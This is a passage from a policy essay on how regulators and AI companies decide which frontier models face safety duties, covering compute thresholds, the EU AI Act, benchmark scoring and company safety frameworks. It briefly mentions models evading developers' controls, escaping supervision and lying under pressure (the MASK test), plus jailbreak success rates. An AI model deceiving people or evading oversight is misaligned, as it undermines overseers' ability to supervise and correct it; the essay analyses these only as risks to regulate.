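The design's weakness is that dangerous models below the compute threshold are never tested. Suppose developers release 200 models, 10 of them dangerous. The tests catch 90 percent of the dangerous models tested and wrongly flag 10 percent of the harmless ones. A high compute threshold selects 40 models for testing, 8 of them dangerous, while a lower threshold selects 80, 9 of them dangerous.

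| | Test every model | High compute threshold | Lower compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 200 | 40 | 80 |
| Dangerous models caught | 9 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| Missed risks | 1 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| False alarms | 19 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

The high threshold cuts testing by 80 percent and false alarms by slightly more, but it nearly triples the missed risks. The shares caught at each stage multiply, so a filter that catches 80 percent followed by tests that catch 90 percent catches 72 percent overall. Better tests can't catch models that the filter excludes, so even perfect tests would miss 2 dangerous models with the high threshold, more than the lower threshold misses with the existing tests.

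The dangerous models that fall below the compute threshold are also likely to be the distilled, efficient or specialised ones, which the tests might have caught easily. A regulator could reduce this problem by adding a second trigger for testing, such as a high score on a benchmark that is cheap to run. If that brought in one of the two dangerous models below the high threshold, the expected number caught would rise from 7.2 to 8.1. The regulator should also test some of the models that the filter leaves out, as it should when it uses a benchmark as a screen.

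### Triggers in American state law

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating developers of the most advanced models. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run, so it avoids the gap in Heim and Koessler's method.

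All of these developers must publish information about a new model when they release it and report serious safety incidents. Only those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses the same compute and revenue figures and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' law is Senate Bill 315.

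A revenue test spares companies that couldn't afford heavy duties, but revenue has little to do with danger. A start-up with billions from investors and nothing to sell could train a model at three times California's compute threshold without having to publish a framework. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, published in June 2026, has a better test. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would cover developers of very large models with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research.

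The California law uses compute and revenue only to determine which developers must have a safety framework, so it is fairly certain in law who needs one. The rest depends on each developer's own thresholds and tests, which have all the problems of capability scores.

### A trigger based on the expected harm

In October 2026, Anthropic was promoting a draft federal bill with a different trigger for its most drastic measure, blocking a model's release or use. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relies on reporting by Politico, says the government could do this only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

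Independent evaluators would periodically examine each developer and its models. If they found such a risk, they would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other federal agency could suspend a model. Anthropic has an interest in that restriction because the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

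This trigger can't saturate, and a developer can't avoid it through distillation if the bill covers the company. But it requires a prediction instead of a measurement. If the final bill set no minimum probability, the judge would have to decide whether a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion attack was enough. "Imminent" also fits biological weapons poorly, since a novice with a model's help might need months to make one. By the time the danger was clearly imminent, blocking the model might not stop the attack.

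Evaluators would still use test scores as evidence of what the model can do, but no score would settle the case automatically, so the evaluators' independence would be crucial. The draft lets developers pay them if the payment doesn't depend on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for stronger protections, including standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

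Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in June. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order against a model's development, release or internal use if it presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counts 11 co-sponsors for it from both parties.

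Neither proposal was law by the start of December 2026, and Baker Botts described Anthropic's as an early, private draft. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive set out broader principles. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. According to a Japanese summary, Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he wants authorities to be able to stop the training or deployment of any model that reaches a given capability level without meeting the matching safety standards. This would make capability thresholds legally binding, and regulators would have to use tests to decide whether a model had crossed one.

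Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in many areas, whereas the October draft would have overridden some state laws. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think states may still move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). For now, compute and revenue are likely to remain the main triggers in the US.

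## Benchmarks in the EU's designation of systemic-risk models

The EU's AI Act also uses training compute as a trigger, but it lets regulators use benchmark scores as well. Either can make a general-purpose model a *systemic-risk model*, the category of general-purpose model with the strictest duties under the Act. Developers must test these models, including by deliberately attacking them, and must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. An open licence doesn't exempt developers from these duties. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), some developers of open-source models can skip certain documentation, but not for a model in this category.

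### The legal routes

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with appropriate technical tools, including benchmarks. The EU presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has these capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model by its own decision if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

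The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue in the notification that, exceptionally, the model poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the developer can't substantiate this, the model stays in the category. A heavily trained but weak model is an obvious candidate for this exception. Its developer would presumably offer low benchmark scores as evidence, so scores could lift the EU's duties on developers as well as trigger them.

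A developer must also notify the Commission if its model has high-impact capabilities but was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. However, Article 51 doesn't specify a benchmark or a threshold score, so the developer has no definite way to tell whether its model qualifies. In practice, training compute probably determines the outcome in almost every case that the Commission doesn't initiate itself.

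The European Commission uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act to decide whether to designate a model. *Recital 111*, an explanatory passage, gives examples such as the size of the training data, the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from its scientific panel, for which it has recruited 60 independent experts.

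The European Commission's *Article 90* allows the panel to send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions of Article 51. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the 60 members, or 31, to agree. The Commission may then investigate but doesn't have to. An alert is probably the best route for a small but dangerous model that no compute threshold would catch, as long as the panel learns of it.

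A developer whose model the Commission has designated in this way must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give new reasons.

The Commission can also change the rules through a *delegated act*, a measure it adopts under powers the Act gives it and that the European Parliament or the Council can block. It can use delegated acts to amend the compute threshold or add benchmarks when necessary to keep up with technology, and to revise the Annex XIII criteria.

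### A bar that moves with the leading models

Under the Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models. The threshold therefore rises whenever the leading models improve, and an unchanged model that was among the best in 2024 could fall below the threshold in 2026.

A relative threshold, which rises as other models improve, makes sense if the EU mainly wants to supervise models whose effects nobody has seen before. But it could release a provider from its duties even though its model is as dangerous as before. A model that can help a novice make a weapon can still do so after ten better models come out.

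The presumption of systemic risk has a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, so as training runs grow, it covers more and more models that are far from the most advanced. Their developers can argue for an exception, but Article 52 reserves exceptions for unusual cases, and most models above the threshold might eventually need one.

People who want to revise the threshold could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to raise or lower it. The Commission would have to raise it to track the most advanced models, but lower it as training methods improve to track a fixed level of danger.

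### Combining benchmarks into one score

Hobbhahn and colleagues propose a way to apply the relative definition with benchmark scores. Their study for the Joint Research Centre doesn't represent the Commission's position, and they leave open whether the method is suitable for deciding a model's legal category. The method has four steps:

1. The regulator runs a wide range of models on several general benchmarks.
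2. It standardises each benchmark's scores by subtracting the average and dividing by a measure of how spread out they are.
3. It uses *principal component analysis* to find the weighted sum of the standardised scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. This sum is the first principal component.
4. It picks a reference model on the border of the category. Any model with at least the same weighted sum has high-impact capabilities.

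Hobbhahn and colleagues tried this with 33 models and four benchmarks. MMLU-Pro covers general knowledge, GPQA-diamond consists of questions that can take an expert more than half an hour, MATH-level-5 is the hardest level of a mathematics test, and HumanEval tests programming. The first principal component accounted for 69 percent of the variation, and they interpret it as general capability. In terms of the original scores, with 1 meaning every answer is correct, it is

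Score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

After standardisation, the four benchmarks count almost equally. A point on GPQA-diamond adds more than a point on HumanEval only because the models' GPQA-diamond scores were closer together.

For illustration, Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the reference model, which gave a cut score of 0.99. The table applies the formula to an invented model.

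| | Weight | GPT-4o's score | Invented model's score | Contribution to invented model's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 0.70 | 1.820 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 0.42 | 1.373 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 0.50 | 1.150 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 0.88 | 1.742 |
| Constant | | | | −5.250 |
| Total | | | | 0.84 |

The hypothetical model falls about 0.15 short of the cut, so it is not designated. It would reach the cut with another 4.7 percentage points on GPQA-diamond, or nine or ten more correct answers out of 198. At a score of 42 percent, the standard error on 198 questions is about 3.5 points, so 4.7 points is only about 1.3 standard errors. If testers replaced the questions with 198 others of the same difficulty, the model would gain at least that much by luck about 9 percent of the time.

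Rounding also matters this close to the threshold. GPT-4o, the reference model, scores only 0.98 on the published formula because Hobbhahn and colleagues rounded the weights for display. A developer using those weights would conclude that GPT-4o falls below the threshold based on it, so a regulator would have to publish the full weights.

The choice of reference model matters much more. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o. With OpenAI's o1-mini as the reference, three would have qualified. Hobbhahn and colleagues chose GPT-4o arbitrarily and thought that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be more realistic by July 2025. The statistics make the comparison between models consistent, but they don't determine how many models should face the duties. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the choice of reference model to the regulator, which would have to weigh legal, policy and risk considerations.

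Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, in which the regulator averages the benchmark scores, possibly with equal weights. The invented model would get 62.5 percent and GPT-4o 63.8 percent, so the result would be the same. The simple average seems better for a legal rule because anyone can check it, and Hobbhahn and colleagues expect it to lose very little accuracy.

### Early exits

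Developers wouldn't have to run every test on weaker models. In the illustrative version, a developer starts with MMLU-Pro and can stop if the model scores below 65 percent. The developer then runs GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, and can stop if the model scores below 40 percent on GPQA-diamond or below 45 percent on MATH-level-5. Only the remaining models need the programming test and two more expensive tests for agents, which are small subsets of SWE-bench Verified and of MLE-Bench, a test of machine-learning engineering. The 33-model trial did not include the two agent tests.

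The exits work well on the 33 models. The MMLU-Pro exit would remove 19, and the other two exits would remove three more. All nine models at or above GPT-4o's level would remain, along with two that fall just short of it.

But an exit can also remove a strong model because of a flawed test. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ranked 31st of the 33 models because it kept running out of tokens before it gave an answer. It scored 49.9 percent on MMLU-Pro, so it would have left at the first step. Hobbhahn and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and call their trial a proof of concept. A regulator could catch such cases by checking any score far below what it would expect from the model's other results or training compute.

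Another oddity in the table of results is that Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta, scores 73.3 percent on MATH-level-5, slightly more than o1-preview, but only 8.3 percent on MMLU-Pro. This may be because the authors estimated a few missing scores from the others. The table's scores helped determine the weights, so a regulator should collect new data before using the method.

### Do these tests still separate the leading models?

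Hobbhahn and colleagues would remove a benchmark from the basket once the three most capable models score within one percentage point of its ceiling. The regulator could set the ceiling below 100 percent if the answer key contains errors.

By February 2025, leading models had little room left to improve on two of the four benchmarks. The top model in the trial, o3-mini, scored 97.0 percent on HumanEval and 95.2 percent on MATH-level-5. If a later model had perfect scores on all four, about 61 percent of its lead over o3-mini in the formula would come from GPQA-diamond, 30 percent from MMLU-Pro and only 9 percent from the other two combined. According to the paper, HumanEval might no longer separate leading models by May 2025, and MMLU-Pro might be close to saturation.

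Models have improved much since then. HumanEval and MATH-level-5 are very unlikely to distinguish between the leading models of late 2026, and MMLU-Pro is probably little better. GPQA-diamond had the most room for improvement, with a best score of 71.7 percent in the trial, but some of its questions may be unanswerable. OpenAI's audit showed that SWE-bench Verified has worse problems. MLE-Bench may be the most useful test left in the basket, though the trial included no results for it.

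The saturation rule would miss some of this. Each problem in a 50-problem subset is worth two percentage points, so the rule would retire the subset only after three models had solved every problem. On the full SWE-bench Verified, the highest score a model could legitimately achieve was probably around 84 percent, and the rule would keep the benchmark unless the regulator had noticed the faults and lowered the ceiling. A rule based on how well a test separates models near the cutoff would be more useful, since the regulator has to decide about those models.

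Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend reviewing the benchmarks, the cutoff, the models and the test instructions every six months. This suits a relative definition, and OpenAI's experience with SWE-bench Verified suggests that less frequent reviews would be too slow. But a company that starts a long training run under one basket of benchmarks might release the model under another, with a different reference model, so it couldn't know in advance which duties would apply. Adopting a delegated act every six months would also be burdensome, so the EU would probably need a way to update the basket without one.

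### How stable is the ranking?

In the annexes, Hobbhahn and colleagues test how much the ranking changes when the data change, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points gave a tau of 0.97, and a standard deviation of 5 points gave 0.91. Leaving out one benchmark gave between 0.91 and 0.93, and leaving out two gave between 0.80 and 0.88. When the weights were calculated from only three randomly chosen models, tau still averaged 0.81.

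They conclude that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary. The overall ranking is stable. With 33 models, a tau of 0.91 means that only about 23 of the 528 pairs switched order.

But tau doesn't measure whether models near the cutoff stay on the same side of it, which a regulator needs to know. Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, scored 0.94, just below the cutoff. With random errors of 2.5 points on each benchmark, it would reach the cutoff about 35 percent of the time. Errors of that size, the smallest tested, barely affect the overall ranking.

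The threshold would work better with a margin for error. Allowing for the sampling error in GPQA-diamond alone, at 95 percent confidence, would lower it to about 0.80 and bring in both Mistral Large and the invented model. The regulator might use the lower threshold to decide which models to examine more closely, and apply the full set of duties only to models clearly above 0.99.

### Adding safety benchmarks

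Even a perfect measure of general ability would not measure risk. A very capable model may have strong safeguards and little tendency to cause harm, while a weaker one may contain a great deal of information about pathogens. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a "dual-trigger" system that uses both capability scores and tests of specific harms. Vanschoren also co-wrote the principal-component proposal and intends the two proposals to work together.

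Every model would first take the general benchmarks and some inexpensive tests for manipulation and loss of control, which might use simulated conversations. Models that scored low and showed no warning signs would normally be exempt from further testing. The rest would take more demanding tests of particular dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Models intended for high-risk uses, such as medical diagnosis, would take these demanding tests regardless of their general ability.

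This would catch some dangerous models that the general score misses. It would still miss a model with modest general ability and unusual knowledge of biology, unless its developer intended it for a high-risk use or it failed a test for manipulation or loss of control. An inexpensive biology test in the first round would catch most of these models.

Vanschoren also leaves unclear how the two triggers would combine. Suppose 20 models have high general ability, 15 fail the safety tests and 10 do both. The category would contain 10 models if both triggers were required and 25 if either were enough. Requiring both would exclude a very capable model that passes the safety tests, even though a user might later remove its safeguards. Requiring only one would better serve the aim of catching weaker but dangerous models, but would also produce more false alarms.

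The larger problem is that the safety tests aren't ready. Vanschoren cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, many of which cover very narrow topics or use questions written by AI models. He considers tests of hacking quite mature, but thinks tests of manipulation and loss of control are still at an early stage. One of his examples for manipulation measures whether a model can persuade another AI to hand over money, which may be a poor measure of how well it persuades people. For loss of control he cites METR's time horizon, which wasn't designed to measure whether a model would escape supervision.

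Some safety benchmarks also measure refusals instead of ability. AI Luminate, a benchmark from the industry group MLCommons, tests resistance to harmful prompts in 12 areas, and many models fail more than 10 percent of the time. A low failure rate is a good sign for the model as released but poor evidence of what someone who stole the weights could do with them.

### Counting users

A model's effect on society may also depend on how many people use it, which Annex XIII treats as a reason for designation. The EU presumes a model has a high impact on its internal market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The Commission must also consider the number of registered end users.

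*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) works out how to count a model's users. It defines reach as the number of people who interact directly with the model. This includes someone who types a question into a chatbot but excludes someone who only reads an article the chatbot wrote, because counting such readers would include nearly everyone on the internet for every major model.

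Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned about bias. For example, a popular model might tend to argue against AI regulation whenever someone asked about it. This would hardly matter in one conversation, but across millions it could shift public opinion. A model doesn't need advanced abilities to cause such harms. They are less severe than a biological attack, but the researchers think they are almost certainly happening already.

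Companies that offer a model to many people would report each month how many users had sent it more than a set number of requests. The regulator would then add up the reports for each model. If a company builds an app with 200,000 users on another company's model, the model's host might see only one customer, but the app company would report the 200,000. The total would be slightly too high, because it would include the app company as a customer and count people more than once if they use the same model through several apps.

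Röttger and colleagues reject downloads and internet searches as measures of use because they track popularity, and reject surveys because respondents often don't know which version of a model they are using. Companies already have figures on use, so reporting them should be easy, although the study doesn't establish whether the Act allows the Commission to require it.

User numbers are easier to obtain than evidence of dangerous capability, but the duties are poorly suited to risks such as political bias, which protecting a model from theft does nothing to reduce. Röttger and colleagues found that the third draft of the EU's code of practice concentrated on risks from advanced capabilities, though its general requirements to assess and reduce risk could also cover bias. They also acknowledge that a trigger based on users could draw attention away from the most severe dangers and strain the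 regulator's resources. User numbers would be a sensible reason to study a model's biases, but a weak one for imposing every duty designed for models that might help someone build a weapon.

User numbers also change from month to month, but a designated developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. The developer of a briefly popular model could therefore remain subject to the duties long after most of its users had left.

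### The position in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, and the European Commission's consolidated text of that date still has the 10²⁵ presumption. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) calls later dates for high-risk AI systems the Omnibus's most significant change. These systems are a separate category from general-purpose models, whose developers have had duties since August 2025.

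The Commission appears to have adopted no delegated act since then to change the compute threshold or add benchmarks. It also doesn't seem to have publicly confirmed designating any model, or to have published the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52 requires.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, which dates from 2023, but that it had not committed to doing so. He expected tens of models to cross it in the following months. Delay gives developers a stable rule, and the Commission has no obviously better one ready. A higher compute threshold would exempt efficient models that are more capable than those of 2023, and the proposed benchmark basket is already out of date.

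The Commission's enforcement powers have changed more than the rules themselves. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards and withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover. It prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if those are not enough.

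In late August the Commission asked companies about their safety and security measures, and by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30 of them, some of them Chinese. Arab 48 notes that the Commission hasn't named the companies and that a request doesn't imply a violation. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, says that the Act can keep up with developments and that the Commission can draw on the scientific panel's recommendations. Until the Commission specifies benchmarks, a developer whose model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP has to judge for itself whether the model matches the most advanced ones.

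## Fixed numbers or expert judgement

A developer in that position might prefer even a mediocre benchmark with a published cut score, because the developer could then tell whether the duties applied. Lawyers describe this as a choice between rules and standards. A rule settles in advance what people must do, such as driving no faster than 55 miles an hour. A standard, such as driving at a reasonable speed, leaves an official or court to decide afterwards whether someone complied. A score trigger is a rule, while OpenAI's biology threshold, which depends on whether a model's help is "meaningful", is a standard.

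### Why institutions want numbers

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that a rule (here, a fixed number) takes more work to write and a standard (here, expert judgement) takes more work to apply. Rules therefore save work overall when officials have to decide many similar cases, as with a speed limit that applies to millions of drivers. Regulators might have to decide about a few dozen advanced AI models a year, and those models differ a lot, so standards are the better choice if workload is the only consideration.

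Fixed numbers have other advantages. Two developers with the same score get the same treatment, even if the regulator trusts one of them more. Developers can predict their duties and budget for them. Outsiders can check the decision, since a company whose threshold is 80 percent should have acted if its model scored 84. A fixed number also helps a safety team resist pressure to release a model, because the team can point to a limit that the company agreed to before it had a launch date. A team that offers only its overall view has to defend that view to colleagues who want the release to go ahead.

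The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numbers when outsiders distrust them. He calls quantification "a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". One of his cases is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which standardised its cost-benefit calculations as railways, electric utilities and rival agencies attacked its dam projects. British actuaries in the 1850s had more standing and could tell a parliamentary committee that no formula would replace their judgement of whether an insurer was sound.

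AI companies are closer to the Corps' position, because they judge their own models and have billions of dollars at stake. But the Corps' engineers still had a lot of discretion over which benefits to count, so their numbers could reassure people even when they were wrong.

### Magic's and xAI's numerical limits

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, set one of the clearest score triggers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the commitment, which applies when a model scores above 50 percent on the LiveCodeBench test at the end of a training run. Magic must then add a full system of dangerous-capability tests and planned safeguards to its policy before it releases such a model or does much further development. If the tests aren't ready, it must halt development until they are.

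LiveCodeBench is a set of competitive programming problems, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *LiveCodeBench*. To solve a problem, a model must write a program that produces the right output on every test case. Magic used the score as a sign that its models were advanced enough to need proper tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, automated AI research, self-replication and help with biological weapons. The score is a poor measure of all four. A model that solves contest problems may be unable to find a flaw in real software, and the problems don't test knowledge of how to grow a pathogen.

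However, the trigger only required Magic to prepare better tests and safeguards, so the score only had to work as a screen and reach 50 percent early enough for that preparation. It was a sensible trigger because a coding company's models would probably get good at programming puzzles before they became dangerous in other ways.

But a trigger like this is useful only once. Microsoft AI (2026) reports 87.7 percent on version 6 of LiveCodeBench for MAI-Thinking-1, a model that it compares with others of similar size. Any competitive coding model would now score far above Magic's cutoff. Once a model passes it, decisions depend on the tests and limits that Magic still had to develop. Magic's illustrative threshold for cyberattacks includes a tenfold fall in an expert's cost of finding new flaws, a number that no benchmark score provides. *Common Elements* still listed the LiveCodeBench trigger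 in December 2025.

xAI, which develops the Grok models, used numbers as ceilings that a model had to stay under before release. In a draft from February 2025, xAI (2025) gave example limits of 15 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test and 65 percent on WMDP's biology questions. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent on the first test and the best models had already reached 35.4 percent, so the company would have needed safeguards to bring a leading model under the limit.

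The framework that xAI (2025) adopted in August listed both tests without limits, but set limits on two other measures. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biology and chemistry, drawn from an internal set that xAI built with the biosecurity group SecureBio. Its dishonesty rate also had to be below 50% on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI (2025) kept both limits in a version dated 30 December.

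The limit on restricted queries measured fairly directly whether the safeguards worked on the questions as written, but attackers can rephrase a question. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to get an answer within 14 attempts. The rate also gives every question equal weight, although one answer about a step where novices usually fail could matter more than ten answers found in a textbook.

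xAI used the MASK limit for the risk of losing control of a model, reasoning that a tendency to deceive may increase that risk. A critic argues in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. That goes a little far, since people would find it harder to supervise a model that lies under pressure. The limit itself is harder to defend. A model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass, and xAI did not explain why it considered this acceptable.

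xAI (2026) removed both limits from the version that took effect on 30 June. It names no benchmark and gives no number for deciding whether to release a model. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence", including how reliable the tests were. xAI refers to risk tiers and safety margins but does not publish them in the framework.

Dropping the MASK limit is easy to justify, because it was a weak measure of the danger. But outsiders also lost the statements they could most easily have checked. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports that Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the cyber limits in xAI's earlier draft, and that xAI left those limits out of the final framework a month later. xAI broke no promise, because the draft wasn't binding, but outsiders could make this comparison only because the draft included numbers.

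### Grading companies on their numbers

That study, which the non-profit SaferAI first published in December 2025, grades twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company scores from 0 to 100 percent on each criterion, with 0 meaning that its framework doesn't mention the matter. Overall scores range from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. Anthropic and OpenAI lead with 34 and 33 percent. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI helped write, comes third with 24.

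SaferAI grades quantified thresholds separately from thresholds in words, and eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less on the quantified ones. It singles out OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, which a model can reach by causing a model generation's worth of progress in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. Google DeepMind lost marks because version 3.0 of its framework defines its thresholds less precisely and no longer gives a doubling in the pace of AI progress as an example.

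Such grading does reward precision over validity, at least on that criterion. SaferAI acknowledges that it checks whether a commitment is present and not whether it is any good, so a company could earn marks for a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. OpenAI's one-fifth is much closer to the danger it concerns than xAI's MASK limit is, but both are quantified. (OpenAI itself calls its figure a lagging indicator, because the acceleration has to happen first.)

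xAI and Magic set numerical thresholds but scored 16 and 11 percent overall, both below the median. No company scored above 50 percent on whether it justifies that its thresholds and safeguards together keep risk acceptable.

The grading also involves judgement. SaferAI reports that no company specifies a measurable standard for its deployment safeguards, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). xAI's limit of 1 in 20 answers looks like such a standard, but SaferAI may have classed it as a measure of risk.

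SaferAI has good reasons to want commitments that outsiders can check. If a company doesn't say how much risk it will accept, it sets the level implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and nobody can tell whether those are enough. A stated level also lets outsiders see any later weakening. California can now fine developers up to $1 million each time they violate their own frameworks, and it would be hard to prove that a developer broke a promise to act "as appropriate". To grade quality as well, SaferAI would have needed internal documents and data on how well safeguards work. It accepts that flexible wording may suit a framework meant mainly to help a company learn.

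But if the number comes from the wrong test, a company can comply with it while the risk grows. Numbers are safer for deciding when to test. Anthropic received full marks for the testing schedule in version 2.2 of its policy, which required a preliminary check of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic had assessed in full. A model qualified if its gain was equivalent to four times the effective compute (a measure that also allows for better algorithms), or if six months of further improvements had accumulated. If those numbers are somewhat wrong, Anthropic runs an expensive assessment too early or too late, but nobody would mistake the numbers for a finding that the model is safe.

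### Anthropic's turn towards judgement

Anthropic relied less on fixed thresholds in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 2.2 paired each threshold with set safeguards, but the new policy centres on regular Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. The reports assess overall risk using evidence about capabilities, threat models and safeguards, and the roadmaps describe planned safety work. Anthropic still uses thresholds such as CB-1 and CB-2, but it no longer promises to pause development whenever its safeguards are inadequate, and would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

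One of Anthropic's reasons was that its thresholds had turned out much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models did well enough on quick biology tests that the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the matter, but newer models appeared before the trials finished. The evidence on biological uplift supports this reason.

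Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace, and that no single company could achieve some of the strictest security measures. These may be good reasons to drop the pause, but they would apply equally if the tests were perfect, so they don't show whether fixed numbers or expert judgement works better.

SaferAI also mentions the argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment. For example, if a finding would automatically stop a company's work, the staff assessing the risk have a reason to look for a different answer. A company that can respond in proportion to the risk may be more willing to admit that a model is dangerous.

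Critics reply that nobody can hold a company to account for its judgement. Outsiders can show that Anthropic broke a promise to pause at a stated level, but almost any decision can be consistent with a promise of careful assessment. Chris Painter of METR told *TIME* that without binary thresholds, danger could increase gradually and no single moment would set off an alarm. SaferAI credits Anthropic with explaining the change to its framework at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind did not do when they weakened their own frameworks, but it warns that discretion limits what regulators can verify.

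The critics are right about enforcement, but outsiders can still scrutinise expert judgement. METR could read Anthropic's February risk report and explain why the evidence didn't support its conclusion on automated research, which is more informative than learning that a score was two points above a limit. But METR had no power to make Anthropic act on the criticism. Judgement is accountable only if a company publishes its reasons and someone outside it can overrule the decision. Anthropic's policy does much more to ensure that the company publishes its reasons than to let outsiders overrule it.

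### The unpublished US framework

The US government has a framework for testing advanced models, but outsiders can't tell whether it relies on numbers or judgement. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government voluntary access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finalised the framework by early August. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the framework was still confidential in September, and the White House had not indicated when it might publish it.

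Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results, or even say which companies took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted Astra, and he called the process "productive". The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, urged the White House to publish the framework.

There is a good case for keeping test questions secret, to prevent contamination. The case for keeping the standards secret is much weaker. If they are secret, the public can't check whether two companies were treated the same, and a company that hasn't taken part can't prepare to meet them.

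### A cut score with a margin of error

The US Supreme Court considered a rigid cut score in *Hall v. Florida* (2014), a death-penalty case. The Constitution forbids executing people with an intellectual disability. Florida would not consider other evidence of a disability unless the defendant had scored 70 or below on an IQ test, and Freddie Lee Hall had scored 71.

The Court ruled five to four that Florida's rule was unconstitutional because it ignored measurement error. A score of 71 generally represents a range of about 66 to 76, at 95 percent confidence. "Intellectual disability is a condition, not a number," the majority wrote. States could still use IQ scores, but they had to let a defendant whose score fell within the margin of error present other evidence, such as how well he managed everyday life.

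Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that Florida already allowed for error by letting defendants take several tests. The majority answered that repeated tests can give the same wrong score if the test is flawed or the examiner administers it badly each time. Weak elicitation causes the same problem when testers repeat a test on an AI model.

A regulator could use a similar design for AI. For example, it could set a threshold of 60 percent on a hacking test and treat any score from 45 up to 60 as inconclusive.

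| Score | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below 45 percent | The developer owes no extra safeguards |
| 45 to below 60 percent | Safeguards apply for 60 days while independent experts test the model on realistic targets and publish a decision |
| 60 percent or more | Safeguards apply unless the developer shows that something inflated the score, such as contamination |

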